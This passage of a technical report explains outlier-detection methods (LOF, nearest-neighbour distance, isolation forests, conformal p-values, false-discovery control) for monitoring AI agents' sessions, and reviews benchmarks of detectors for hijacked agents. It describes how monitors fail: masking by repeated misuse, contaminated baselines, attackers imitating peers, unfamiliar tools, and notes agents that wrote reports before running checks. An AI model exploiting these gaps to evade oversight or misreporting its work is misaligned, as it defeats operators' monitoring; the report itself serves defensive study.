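*LOF*, published the same year by Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues, illustrates the problem with 400 records in a loose cluster, 100 in a tight one, and a stray record just outside the tight cluster. If records in the loose cluster are farther apart than the stray record is from the tight cluster, no choice of radius and count separates the stray record from the 400. The paper's *local outlier factor* (LOF) therefore compares the density around a record with the density around its neighbours.

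The calculation begins with D_k, called the *k-distance*. The neighbourhood N_k(p) contains every record no farther from p than D_k(p), so it can hold more than k records if there are ties.

The next quantity is the *reachability distance* from p to a neighbour o:

reach_k(p, o) = max(D_k(o), d(p, o)).

The reachability distance from p to o is the ordinary distance between them or o's k-distance, whichever is larger. Taking the larger value smooths out chance differences between records that are all close together, and it also makes the measure asymmetric. The reachability distance from 18 to 13 is max(2, 5) = 5, while from 13 to 18 it is max(6, 5) = 6.

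The *local reachability density* is the inverse of the average reachability distance from p to its neighbours:

lrd_k(p) = |N_k(p)| / Σ reach_k(p, o), summed over the neighbours o.

For the agent at 18, the reachability distances are 5 and 6, which average 5.5, so its density is 1/5.5 ≈ 0.18. For the agent at 13, the distances are 1 (to the agent at 12) and 2 (to the agent at 11), which average 1.5, so its density is 1/1.5 ≈ 0.67. The agent at 12 also has a density of 0.67.

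LOF is the average density of the neighbours divided by the density of the record itself:

LOF_k(p) = (1 / |N_k(p)|) · Σ lrd_k(o) / lrd_k(p).

The agent at 18 gets 0.67/0.18, or exactly 5.5/1.5 = 3.67. The table gives the results for all nine agents.

| Records per task | Two nearest neighbours | Distance score | Average reachability distance | LOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11, 12 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.00 |
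| 11 | 10, 12 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 11, 13 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.00 |
| 13 | 12, 11 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.00 |
| 18 | 13, 12 | 6 | 5.5 | 3.67 |
| 40 | 50, 60 | 20 | 15 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 40, 60 | 10 | 15 | 1.00 |
| 60 | 50, 70 | 10 | 15 | 1.00 |
| 70 | 60, 50 | 20 | 15 | 1.00 |

The report agents are ten times as spread out as the look-up agents, but so are their neighbours, so the factor of ten cancels in the LOF. Breunig and colleagues prove that a record deep inside an even cluster has an LOF close to 1. They also prove a lower and an upper bound for every LOF. The lower bound is the smallest reachability distance from the record to its neighbours, divided by the largest from those neighbours to their own neighbours. The upper bound is the largest distance from the record to its neighbours, divided by the smallest from those neighbours to theirs. For the agent at 18, these bounds are 5/2 = 2.5 and 6/1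 = 6.

The same cancellation has a drawback. If the look-up agents read 3.0, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 records per task and the ninth agent read 3.8, its LOF would still be 3.67, although it reads only half a record more than its neighbour. Agents on one model tend to form very uniform groups, where a trivial difference can get a high score. An operator can guard against this by also requiring a minimum difference in the original units.

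No single LOF value marks an outlier in every dataset. Breunig and colleagues tried the method on 375 players in Germany's top football league in the 1998/99 season, using games played, goals per game and position. The highest LOF was 1.87, compared with 6.0 in a set of ice hockey statistics. Hans-Jörg Butt, who ranked third among the footballers, was a goalkeeper with seven goals in a season when no other goalkeeper scored any. Seven goals would be ordinary for a forward, but the method found him without a separate comparison for goalkeepers. He scored them because he took his team's penalties, a duty that set him apart from other goalkeepers, just as serving the wholesaler sets that agent apart from its peers.

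It is easy to see why Butt is on the list because the data have only three features. With many features, a single distance doesn't show which of them is unusual, as *Securing Your Transactions* (Menahem, Schclar and colleagues, 2012) points out. The paper's detector, built for messages in XML, a structured format, measures each feature separately so that it can identify the source of an anomaly. But separate scores can miss an odd combination of ordinary values, such as a deletion during a refund. Without a new detector, a reviewer can also list the features on which a flagged session differs most from its neighbours.

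### How outliers hide one another

Suppose the retailer now sets up two more agents by copying the ninth, and they read 18.5 and 19 records per task. The agent at 18 behaves as before, but its two nearest neighbours are now its copies, at distances of 0.5 and 1, so its distance score falls from 6 to 1. Its average reachability distance falls to 0.75 and its LOF to 0.88, which is lower than any look-up agent's LOF. The agent at 19 also gets 0.88, and the one at 18.5 gets 1.33.

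When each record is compared with its k nearest neighbours, k + 1 near-identical outliers can hide one another because each has k others close by. This is called *masking*. To detect a group of m similar outliers, k has to be at least m, so that every member has at least one neighbour outside the group. The six refund agents with the faulty search tool looked normal because the retailer compared each with five peers. With six, each would have had an ordinary agent among its neighbours, and its distance score would have jumped to about 55.

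Raising k to 3 also returns the distance score of the agent at 18 to 5, because its third neighbour is at 13. The LOF score recovers less well, as the table shows for the enlarged pool of eleven agents.

| | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance score of the agent at 18 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| LOF of the agent at 18 | 0.88 | 1.45 | 0.95 |
| Highest LOF of a look-up agent | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.05 |
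| LOF of the report agents | 1.00 | 1.04 to 1.81 | 2.22 to 2.66 |

At k = 3, two of the agent's three neighbours are still its copies, whose equally low density pulls the ratio towards 1. At k = 4, the score drops again because there are only four look-up agents, so each one's fourth neighbour is the agent at 18. Their densities fall to about the same level, so the contrast disappears.

Ramaswamy and colleagues' distance is less fragile here, but it still doesn't rank the agent at 18 near the top. At k = 3, the report agents score between 20 and 30. Raising k removes the masking but doesn't solve the problem of unequal spreads.

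Masking also occurs when operators score sessions instead of agents. If the agent at 18 handles 300 tasks a week, all in much the same way, its sessions form a dense group. With k = 20, each session has twenty close neighbours from the same agent and looks normal. The retailer can prevent this by taking a session's neighbours only from other agents' sessions, as a peer comparison should. Standard software packages don't apply this restriction by default.

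Exact duplicates cause a different failure. Suppose k = 2 and three refund sessions each read exactly 3 records. The distances between them are all zero, so their average reachability distance is zero and their density, which is its reciprocal, is infinite. The LOF of each session is then one infinite density divided by another, which is undefined. A fourth session with 4 reads has a density of 1 and neighbours with infinite density, so its LOF is infinite even though it read only one more record. The distance score is 0 for each of the three duplicates and 1 for the fourth session.

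Breunig and colleagues mention the problem and suggest using the *k-distinct-distance*, which extends the neighbourhood until it includes k records at different positions. This is more important for agent logs than for most data, because counts are whole numbers and thousands of sessions can have identical counts. It also stops exact copies from filling a neighbourhood on their own, but not near-copies such as 18, 18.5 and 19.

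### When k is too large

The opposite error affects the report agents in the table. At k = 4, each one's fourth-nearest neighbour is outside its group of four. For the agent at 70, this neighbour is the agent at 19, which is 51 records away in a much denser part of the data. All four report agents get an LOF above 2, although they have done nothing unusual, while the agent at 18 gets 0.95. An operator who raised k to prevent masking would investigate the wrong agents.

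Breunig and colleagues show the same effect with groups of 10, 35 and 500 records. Members of the largest group have an LOF close to 1 for every k. Members of the group of 10 are strong outliers for k between 10 and 35. From k = 36 on, the neighbourhoods of records in the group of 35 include records from the group of 10, and the two groups behave like one group of 45. At k = 45, the neighbourhoods of these 45 records include records from the group of 500, and the 45 begin to look like outliers. Breunig and colleagues say that whether 35 similar records are a legitimate cluster or 35 outliers depends on the application.

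"LOF: Identifying Density-Based Local Outliers" suggests trying a range of values for k instead of one. The lower limit should be at least 10, since smaller values can give high scores by chance even in evenly spread data. The lower limit also sets the smallest group that can serve as a standard for others, which is why the four look-up agents failed to do so at k = 4. The upper limit is the largest group of similar records that the analyst would want to regard as outliers. Each record keeps its highest LOF over the range, because LOF can rise and fall several times as k grows and an average could dilute a strong result at one value.

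Taking the highest score catches masked outliers, but it also includes the false alarms from every k. In the pool of eleven agents, over k from 2 to 4, the agent at 18 still scores 1.45 and the report agents still score 2.2 to 2.7. This pool is well below the recommended minimum. With thousands of sessions, the retailer could follow the advice, but it would still have to decide how many sessions make a job legitimate. If it handles 40 requests from hospitals in a quarter and sets the upper limit for k at 100, the hospital requests may look like outliers only because there are too few of them.

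### Isolation forests and clusters

An *isolation forest*, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2008, scores records without measuring distances to neighbours. To build each tree, the program picks a random feature and a random value within its range, splits the records there, and repeats the process on each part until records stand alone. A record's score depends on the average number of splits needed to isolate it over many trees. *How to spot outliers* (2026) explains that a record that takes fewer splits to isolate is more anomalous.

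If every tree continues until each agent is alone, we can calculate the average number of cuts needed to isolate each of the original nine agents over all random trees. The agent at 70 takes 2.4 cuts, because a single cut anywhere between 60 and 70 separates it from the rest. The agents at 18, 40 and 60 take about 3.2 each, the agent at 50 takes 3.4, and the look-up agents take between 3.8 and 4.8. The forest, like the distance score, therefore ranks 70 as the strongest outlier. It scores 18 about the same as ordinary report agents, because isolating a value in the middle takes a cut on both sides. Isolation forests are good at finding records at the edges of the data and in large empty regions, but less good at finding a record that is unusual only compared with a tight group beside it.

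DBSCAN, a clustering method, labels each record as *noise* or not, without giving it a score. The analyst sets a radius and a minimum number of records. Records with enough others within the radius form clusters, together with the records on their edges, and the rest are noise. With a minimum of three records, counting the record itself, a radius of 2 makes the look-up agents a cluster and everyone else noise. A radius of 10 makes the report agents a cluster too, but it also puts 18 in the look-up cluster. No radius leaves 18 as the only noise, because 18 is 5 away from its neighbour and the report agents are 10 away from theirs. Breunig and colleagues add that clustering algorithms are designed to find good clusters, so they treat noise as a by-product and don't measure how far out a noisy record lies. DBSCAN can still help an operator see which groups exist before choosing k.

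### What large comparisons found

A constructed example can make any method look good, so it helps to compare detectors on many datasets. *ADBench* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022), for several years the standard reference, tested 30 algorithms on 57 datasets from fields such as health care and finance. None of the 14 unsupervised algorithms, which used no labels, was statistically better than the rest overall.

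The methods performed differently once Han and colleagues controlled the type of anomaly. They fitted a statistical model to the normal records of each dataset, discarded the real anomalies and generated new ones. LOF did best on local anomalies, which they made by increasing the model's variance around its clusters. The k-nearest-neighbour distance did best on global anomalies, which they drew at random from slightly beyond the full range of the data. As expected from masking, LOF did poorly on clustered anomalies, which sit together far from the normal records.

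They also tested masking directly by copying the anomalies in each dataset up to six times. At six copies, the unsupervised methods lost a median of 16% of their AUROC, while methods that learned from labels barely changed. More generally, with only 1% of the anomalies labelled, most methods that combine labelled and unlabelled records beat the best unsupervised one. A retailer whose reviewers have confirmed even a few bad sessions should therefore use those labels, though labels helped less when the task was to find local or global anomalies of varied kinds.

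Bouman and Bukhsh (2023), in *Unsupervised anomaly detection algorithms on real-world data*, compared 32 unsupervised algorithms on 52 datasets. Scoring points by their distance to the k-th neighbour significantly outperformed most of the other methods. The datasets fell into two clusters, one with mostly local anomalies and one with mostly global anomalies. A nearest-neighbour method performed best on the local datasets, and an extended version of the isolation forest performed best on the global ones.

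LOF ranks slightly ahead of the simple distance in the largest recent comparison, *MacrOData* (Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues, 2026), which tested 14 methods on 2,446 datasets. Of these datasets, 790 contain real anomalies such as fraud and equipment failure, 856 were adapted from classification problems, and 800 are synthetic. *MacrOData* ranked the methods on each dataset by how well they placed the anomalies at the top of the list. Some of the average ranks follow, where 1 would mean that a method came first on every dataset.

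| Method | Average rank among 14 |
|---|---|
| OutFormer (pretrained neural network) | 4.84 |
| EGMM (ensemble of Gaussian mixtures) | 4.88 |
| TabPFN-OD (pretrained neural network) | 5.22 |
| LOF | 6.20 |
| k-nearest-neighbour distance | 6.68 |
| Isolation forest | 9.56 |

The ranks vary by three or four places from one dataset to another, so the gap between LOF and the distance score is a poor guide to how they compare on any single dataset. Ding and colleagues argue that the distance score did so well in earlier tests because the anomalies in *ADBench* mostly stand out on many features at once, like random noise, and a distance over all features detects such anomalies well. A hijacked session that is ordinary except for one tool call does not stand out in this way.

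The pretrained networks learn from many datasets, in some cases entirely synthetic, and then score a new one without tuning. This is an advantage over LOF, since an operator without labels can't tell which k is best. But OutFormer's lead would be more convincing if it came from an independent test. *From Zero to Hero* (2026), which presents OutFormer, describes the two real-world parts of the *MacrOData* collection as its own benchmarks, so the method and most of the test come from the same project.

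Ding and colleagues trained every method on normal records only, whereas Han and colleagues left anomalies in the training data, which is closer to a retailer's unreviewed logs. These benchmarks were not built from AI agents' traces, so their results are better suited to drawing up a shortlist than to choosing a single method. If the retailer knows each session's task and compares sessions with similar tasks, the groups will have more similar spreads, and the simple distance is easier to explain to an auditor. For a pool of mixed jobs without labels, LOF is a better first choice than the simple distance.

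### Computing cost and live data

The direct way to find each record's neighbours is to calculate the distance between every pair of records. For 10,000 weekly sessions, that means about 50 million distances, which a modern computer can calculate quickly, but for a million sessions it means 500 billion. The computing time grows with the square of the number of records and in proportion to the number of features.

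Ramaswamy and colleagues reduce the computation by stopping most score calculations early. Suppose the retailer wants the twenty strangest sessions, and the weakest of the twenty found so far has a score of 9. Once the program finds k records within 9 of a new session, that session can't enter the list, so the program moves on. Their faster algorithm first divides the data into clusters and calculates upper and lower bounds on the scores in each, so that it can discard whole clusters at once. In their tests, it was more than ten times as fast as the simpler algorithms.

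LOF needs the neighbours of every record, because each score depends on the densities around other records. Once these neighbours are found, computing the densities and ratios takes time proportional to the number of records. Breunig and colleagues sped up the search with a spatial index, a data structure that stores nearby records together. The index worked very well with 2 and 5 features but much less well with 10 and 20. With text embeddings of 768 numbers, an exact search may have to compare each record with every other record.

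How much the pairwise search slows the k-nearest-neighbour distance and LOF depends on the software and hardware. *RIFT* (2026), which presents a new tree-based detector, left both out of its tests on datasets with more than 20,000 records or 500 features, because some algorithms didn't finish in reasonable time. Ding and colleagues ran both on far larger datasets and recommend LOF as a lightweight option for computers without a graphics processor. An isolation forest avoids the pairwise search, and its training time grows only slightly faster than the number of records. On the smaller datasets in *RIFT*, the original 2008 isolation forest performed about as well as the new detector, with a mean AUROC of 0.756 against 0.753.

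Live monitoring is easier if the baseline stays fixed. A new session then needs one comparison with each stored record, 10,000 in the retailer's case, and the stored densities don't change. If each new session also joins the baseline, it can shorten the k-distances of the records around it. This changes the reachability distances to those records, then the densities of the records that have them as neighbours, and finally the LOF of records that have those as neighbours. The changes stay local. When the agents at 18.5 and 19 joined the pool, the scores of the look-up and report agents at k = 2 did not change.

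A baseline that only grows will eventually contain a lot of outdated behaviour, so an operator may keep a sliding window, such as the last four weeks. *Stream Assembly Is an Uncontrolled Treatment in Streaming Intrusion-Detection Benchmarks* (2026) cites two tree-based methods designed for this, isolation forests with a sliding window and the related robust random cut forests. Masking then depends on how many similar sessions fall within the window. With k = 20, the first twenty sessions of a new kind of misuse can stand out, but the twenty-first has twenty close neighbours and looks normal. The retailer can keep a session out of the baseline until somebody has reviewed its alert, but a session that never raised an alert will still get in.

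### What the scores take for granted

All these methods assume that normal behaviour is dense, meaning that each normal session has many others like it. This is reasonable for refunds, but less so for an agent that does research or writes software, where every task may be different and an honest session may have no close neighbours. The methods also differ in the kind of density they assume. *Hierarchical Reference Sets for Robust Unsupervised Detection of Scattered and Clustered Outliers* (2026) reports that variants of LOF did worse on datasets where most outliers were scattered individually, and attributes this to the variants' assumptions about the size or density of clusters.

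These methods assume that bad behaviour is sparse. Car insurance offers some evidence on whether unusual behaviour goes with bad outcomes. *Enhancing Claim Classification with Feature Extraction from Anomaly-Detection-Derived Routine and Peculiarity Profiles* (Duval, Boucher and Pigeon, 2022) used LOF, an isolation forest and the Mahalanobis distance to score 7.4 million trips by 4,834 insured vehicles. Each trip was compared with the same vehicle's other trips and, separately, with the trips of all vehicles. Features from the comparison with all vehicles improved predictions of which drivers would make a claim. This supports using peer comparison to rank risks. But an insurer can profit from a weak average relationship, whereas the retailer has to decide about individual sessions. An attacker who knows about the detector also has a reason to imitate everyone else, which a driver does not.

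The remaining assumption is that the baseline is mostly clean, but a mostly clean baseline can still hide misuse. A new session gets a low distance score if the baseline contains k sessions like it, however large the baseline is. With k = 20, twenty similar bad sessions are enough, and a baseline of 10,000 sessions that contains them can still be 99.8% clean. If k stays the same, more data makes the problem worse, because a misuse that occurs in 0.2% of sessions leaves 2 examples among 1,000 sessions, 20 among 10,000 and 200 among 100,000.

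If the retailer raised k to 250 for the largest of these baselines, the 200 bad sessions would stand out again, but so would 150 legitimate sessions for hospital customers.

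## From a score to an alert when bad actions are rare

The retailer's staff can't read 10,000 traces a week, so the operator has to pick a score above which a reviewer looks at the session. No single cutoff works for every dataset, since an LOF of 2 can be extreme in one and ordinary in another.

### Setting a threshold

The simplest threshold is a fixed percentile. The retailer might raise an alert for every session that scores higher than 99% of the baseline, which gives about 100 alerts a week as long as the week resembles the baseline. If it recalculates the percentile from each week's scores, it gets 100 alerts whether the agents have behaved perfectly or somebody has hijacked a third of them. A percentile from an earlier period is more informative because the number of alerts can change. A week with 400 alerts means something is different, though the only difference may be a change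 in the returns policy.

An operator can also decide how many sessions to flag by how many its reviewers can read. If two reviewers can each read 30 session traces a week, they read the 60 with the highest scores. This limits the workload, but a hijacked session ranked 61st goes unread, and in a week with no bad actions the reviewers still read 60 harmless sessions.

An operator who has labelled attacks can choose the threshold that catches a given share of them. Abbasi and colleagues set theirs to flag 80% of the attacks in the training data. On new sessions from the same benchmark, the detector that uses the order of calls caught only 68% of attacks.

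### Conformal p-values

A *conformal p-value* turns any outlier score into a number with a known false-alarm rate. The operator counts how many baseline sessions score at least as high as the new one and calculates

p = (1 + number of baseline scores at least as high) / (n + 1),

where n is the number of baseline sessions. If 4 of 999 baseline sessions score at least as high as a new refund session, p = 5/1,000 = 0.005. The added 1 counts the new session itself, so p can never be lower than 1/(n + 1).

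*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) states the guarantee that for an ordinary session, the probability that p is at most t is no greater than t. This is because, if the new session comes from the same source as the 999 others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 1% chance of landing in the top ten. The guarantee holds for any distribution of scores, whether they come from LOF or the k-nearest-neighbour distance.

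The rank argument needs *exchangeable* sessions, which means that shuffling the order of the new session and the baseline sessions would leave their joint distribution unchanged. A new returns policy breaks this condition because sessions from before and after the change differ. The condition also fails if the baseline comes from ten agents and the new session comes from an eleventh that behaves differently. Agents that share a model raise a further question about exchangeability, which a later section discusses. *ConfHit* (2026), a paper on generative design, notes that statisticians can adapt the p-value when only the mix of circumstances has changed, for example because wholesalers now send more of the requests.

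The operator must also rank new sessions against sessions that were not used to define the score. Bates and colleagues split the clean data in two, learn the score from one half and rank new records against the other. This is easy to get wrong with nearest-neighbour scores. If the retailer searches for neighbours in a pool that includes the baseline sessions, each baseline session is counted as its own neighbour at distance zero. The baseline scores then come out too low, and ordinary new sessions get p-values that are too small.

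The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed attacks. A program that gave every session a random score would produce valid p-values, and at a threshold of 0.01 it would flag 1% of hijacked sessions and 1% of ordinary ones. Undetected attacks in the baseline also make new attacks harder to detect. If nine of the 999 baseline sessions are hijacked and outscore a new hijacked session, its p-value can't be lower than 0.01.

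Even the false-alarm rate holds only on average over all the baselines the retailer might have collected, and the retailer has just one. With 999 independent baseline sessions and a threshold of 0.01, about 19 in 20 retailers would have an actual false-alarm rate between 0.5% and 1.7%. Bates and colleagues offer stricter p-values that are valid for at least a chosen share of users, such as 90%, but these sometimes detect fewer outliers.

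### Testing thousands of sessions at once

If the retailer flags every session with p ≤ 0.01, 10,000 ordinary sessions a week will produce about 100 false alarms. The traditional remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable chance of any false alarm by the number of tests. To keep that chance below 5% for the week, the retailer would flag only sessions with p ≤ 0.05/10,000 = 0.000005. Since p can't be lower than 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of sessions in the baseline, no session could be flagged until the baseline held about 200,000 sessions.

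The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It accepts some false alerts and limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of ordinary sessions among those flagged. The operator sorts the m p-values from lowest to highest, finds the largest i for which

p₍ᵢ₎ ≤ q · i / m,

and flags the i sessions with the lowest p-values. Here q is the share of false alerts that the operator will tolerate.

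Suppose the retailer tests 10,000 sessions with q = 20%. With 999 baseline sessions, the lowest possible p-value is 0.001, and q · i / m reaches 0.001 only when i is 50. About 10 ordinary sessions will outscore the whole baseline by chance, so the procedure typically flags nothing unless about 40 bad sessions do too. Twenty hijacked sessions, each stranger than anything in the baseline, would usually raise no alert. With 9,999 baseline sessions, the lowest p-value is 0.0001, about one ordinary session will outscore the baseline by chance, and four hijacked ones are enough to raise an alert. A larger baseline therefore helps here, although it made masking worse when k stayed the same.

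All the p-values depend on the same baseline, so an unlucky baseline distorts all of them in the same direction. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure still limits the false discovery rate on average. Other procedures fail, including Fisher's combination test, which merges all the p-values to test whether the new records contain any outliers. When the baseline is large and there are three times as many new records, a Fisher test designed to raise a false alarm 5% of the time does so 20.5% of the time.

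A "discovery" in this theory is any session that doesn't come from the baseline distribution. The 150 sessions for hospital customers would all count as correct discoveries, although the agents did nothing wrong in them. So even if the false discovery rate is held at 20%, reviewers could get a list of sessions with no misuse in any of them.

### Why most alerts are false

Reviewers care more about *precision*, the share of alerts that are for bad sessions, meaning those that contain the behaviour the detector is meant to find. Precision depends on three quantities: the *prevalence*, π, which is the share of all sessions that are bad; the detection rate, or true-positive rate (TPR), which is the share of bad sessions that the detector flags; and the false-positive rate (FPR), which is the share of good sessions that it flags.

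Among N sessions, πN are bad, and the detector flags TPR · πN of them. The other (1 − π)N are good, and it flags FPR · (1 − π)N of those. Dividing the true alerts by all alerts cancels N:

precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR).

If 0.1% of 100,000 sessions are bad, a detector with an 80% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate flags 80 of the 100 bad sessions and 999 of the 99,900 good ones. Its precision is 80/1,079, or 7.4%. The same detector would have very different precision at other prevalences.

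| Prevalence | Bad sessions | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,000 | 40,000 | 500 | 98.8% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 8,000 | 900 | 89.9% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 800 | 990 | 44.7% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 80 | 999 | 7.4% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 8 | 1,000 | 0.8% |

At a prevalence of 0.1%, a higher detection rate barely improves precision. Catching all 100 bad sessions would raise precision only to 9.1%. Halving the false-positive rate instead would raise it to 13.8%. For half the alerts to be correct, the operator would have to cut the false-positive rate to 0.08%.

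Whether 7.4% is good enough depends on what the operator does with an alert. In an audit, the detector would save a great deal of work, because a reviewer would open 13 or 14 flagged traces for each bad one, compared with 1,000 traces picked at random. Reviewing every flagged trace would still take 180 hours at ten minutes each. If the retailer stopped flagged agents automatically, it would interrupt 999 legitimate sessions to prevent 80 bad ones. The detector would also miss 20 bad sessions, a number the retailer could estimate only by reviewing a random sample of unflagged sessions.

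### What a high AUROC leaves out

Some detector studies instead report the AUROC, which doesn't require choosing a threshold. The AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate at each threshold from the highest score to the lowest.

The true-positive rate is calculated only from bad sessions and the false-positive rate only from good ones, so the ROC curve is the same whether half the sessions are bad or one in ten thousand. The area under the curve also weights false-positive rates between 50% and 60% as heavily as those between 0% and 10%, although an operator who faces rare attacks can use only the lowest rates.

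Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacked or anomalous agents. They found these through targeted searches up to September 2026 and caution that they may have missed others. In test sets with both classes, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the set. No evaluation varied this share, and only four reported a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold, such as the AUROC. Six included no test on a second benchmark or source, and only one considered attackers who adapt to the detector.

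To find out what such evaluations fail to show, Abbasi and colleagues calculated the precision of several detectors on AgentDrift, the synthetic benchmark of hijacked sessions, assuming that 2% of sessions were attacks. The table also includes AlignmentCheck, a monitor from Meta's LlamaFirewall security software. AlignmentCheck gives a language model the user's request and the agent's actions so far, and prompts the model to judge whether the latest action serves a goal the user did not set. They ran it with two models, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

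| Detector | AUROC | Attacks flagged | Other sessions flagged | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten behavioural features | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 0.054 |
| Features and tool counts | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 0.076 |
| Features and order of calls | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 0.238 |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 0.073 |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude | 0.817 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 0.054 |

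The detector that combines features with tool counts has an AUROC of 0.879, but at a 2% attack rate it would raise 203 alerts per 1,000 sessions, with about 12 false alerts for each true one. If only 0.1% of sessions were attacks, its precision would be 0.4%. Adding the order of calls raises the AUROC by only 0.057 but triples the precision, because the detector then flags far fewer harmless sessions. The word-frequency model flagged no harmless sessions, but it had probably learned the benchmark's text templates.

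Precision depends on the kind of harmless session as well as the attack rate. AgentDrift contains "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are hard to tell from attacks. The detector with an AUROC of 0.879 flagged 38.7% of these but only 11.8% of the plainly benign sessions. At the same 2% attack rate, its precision would be 0.117 if all the harmless sessions were plainly benign and 0.039 if all were hard negatives. A retailer with many wholesalers and hospitals among its customers should therefore expect worse precision than one that serves only consumers, even with the same detector and number of attacks.

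An overall detection rate can also hide large differences between types of attack. *AgentDrift* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reports results for a deliberately crude detector that uses six surface features and no information about order. It flagged 55% of attacked sessions overall, but the rate was 88% for full hijacks, 23% for hijacks with delayed execution and only 8% for partial hijacks. It also flagged 10.5% of benign sessions, so a partial hijack was slightly less likely to raise an alert than a benign session.

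### New tools and new benchmarks

Agents often acquire new tools, and a detector trained on old sessions may handle them poorly. Abbasi and colleagues tested this by hiding a growing share of tool names from trained detectors. With every name visible, the order-of-calls detector did best, followed by the one with tool counts and then the one with behavioural features alone. The ranking changed at some point as the share of calls to known tools fell from 78% to 48%. With no names visible, the ranking had reversed. The order-of-calls detector scored 0.674, the one with tool counts scored 0.787, and the one with behavioural features alone stayed at 0.830 because it doesn't use tool names.

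False alarms increased even more. With no known tools, the order-of-calls detector flagged 74% of harmless sessions, up from 4.5%. Its training data contained no unknown tools, so its response to them was essentially arbitrary, and in this case strongly favoured "attack". Abbasi and colleagues largely fixed this by replacing a fifth of the tool names with an "unknown" marker during training. The false-positive rate then stayed between 5% and 7%, although the AUROC still fell from 0.943 to 0.794. When they tested detectors on entire subject areas with unfamiliar tools, the rankings reversed in several areas of AgentDrift, but not consistently in a similar test on another benchmark, AgentDojo.

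An operator might try to restore the usual number of alerts by choosing a new threshold. When Abbasi and colleagues did this with 200 unlabelled sessions from a new subject area, the order-of-calls detector raised a normal number of alerts but on the wrong sessions, catching only 12% to 27% of attacks.

Abbasi and colleagues used recorded runs by five commercial models on AgentDojo, which consists of tasks in office software, travel booking, banking and Slack. They kept 2,294 runs in which an attack had succeeded and 392 without an attack. Detectors trained on AgentDrift had AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52 on these runs, no better than guessing. The detector that used tool counts flagged 22.5% of the hijacked runs and 22.4% of the benign ones. The same kinds of detectors had AUROCs between 0.741 and 0.996 when trained on other AgentDojo tasks, so the runs contain a signal that a detector can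 learn.

Some of that signal has little to do with how a hijacked agent behaves. Five fixed attack phrases appear in 99.6% of the hijacked AgentDojo runs and in none of the benign ones. GPT-4o also produced 81% of the hijacked runs. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* has a similar imbalance in its main collection, where the benign sessions come from eight models but the attacks all target a single one. A detector could do well there partly by recognising the model. Abbasi and colleagues can't say which difference caused the failure, because the two benchmarks they compared differ in so many ways, including tools, attacks and labels.

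AlignmentCheck did much better on AgentDojo, with an AUROC of 0.930 using Llama and 0.934 using Claude. It wasn't trained on either benchmark, and it checks an action against the user's request instead of against past attacks, which may explain why it transfers. But Meta had already evaluated its prompt on AgentDojo, so the result may be optimistic. At a 2% attack rate, its own alert rule would have a precision of 0.096 with Llama and 0.320 with Claude. The Claude figure is based on false alarms among only 392 benign runs, and its 95% interval is 0.203 to 0.591. The same setup had a precision of only 0.054 on AgentDrift, so a good result on one benchmark doesn't guarantee a good result on an operator's own sessions.

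Most of these detectors are classifiers trained on labelled attacks, and AlignmentCheck is a language model with a fixed prompt, so the results don't test peer-group outlier detection. The precision formula applies to any detector, but the AUROC figures don't carry over. For example, new tools may cause fewer problems when sessions are compared with those of current peers. If all thirty refund agents receive a new tool on Monday, sessions that use it will be far from last month's baseline but close to one another.

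### Detectors built for agent traces

*TraceAegis*, which splits sessions into units as described earlier, is closer to a baseline because it learns from normal sessions. A language model summarises units with the same sequence of tools into a rule. If knee pain led to orthopaedics in one past session and arm pain did in another, the rule lists both symptoms as reasons for an orthopaedic referral. A new session raises an alert if it contains a unit that has never occurred before, or if a familiar unit violates its rule's conditions. Since one past occurrence makes a unit familiar, a single undetected attack in the training logs could let later copies pass the check on tool order. A nearest-neighbour score with k = 1 has the same weakness.

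*TraceAegis* tests the method on a clinic agent and a purchasing agent, with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal sessions for each. Half the abnormal sessions have an unfamiliar order of calls, and the other half have a familiar order but make no sense. On the clinic sessions, with DeepSeek-V3 as the language model, the method had a precision of 0.967 and detected 96.3% of the abnormal sessions. The same model without the rules had a precision of 0.940 but detected only 77.7%. In a trial at a technology company, *TraceAegis* detected 132 of 140 manipulated sequences, including some in which an agent wrote its report before running the checks.

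Abbasi and colleagues report that about half the test sessions in the *TraceAegis* evaluation were abnormal. At that share, the clinic figures imply a false-positive rate of about 3.3%. With the same detection and false-positive rates, precision would be about 37% if 2% of sessions were abnormal, and about 3% if 0.1% were. The rules may still be useful to a reviewer, because an alert comes with a reason the reviewer can quickly check, such as a referral that doesn't fit the symptoms.

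Another system, from *TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tries to find the step at which a session went wrong. Liu and colleagues started with correct sessions, inserted an error at a known step and had a language model continue from there. The errors include faulty reasoning, pointless loops and carrying on after the task was finished or had become impossible. The collection has 63,484 sessions, half of them normal. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on about 90% of the sessions and kept the rest for testing.

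On held-out sessions, the trained model had a precision of 82.9% and a detection rate of 82.5%, compared with 79.1% and 69.0% for the untrained version. Training made a much larger difference when the model also had to name the faulty step and describe the error, raising the share of correct answers from 5.5% to 53.8%. When Liu and colleagues excluded all tasks in simulated physical environments from the training data, the model recognised faulty sessions in that area almost as well as before, but it located the error in only 38% of cases, compared with 53% for a model trained on such tasks.

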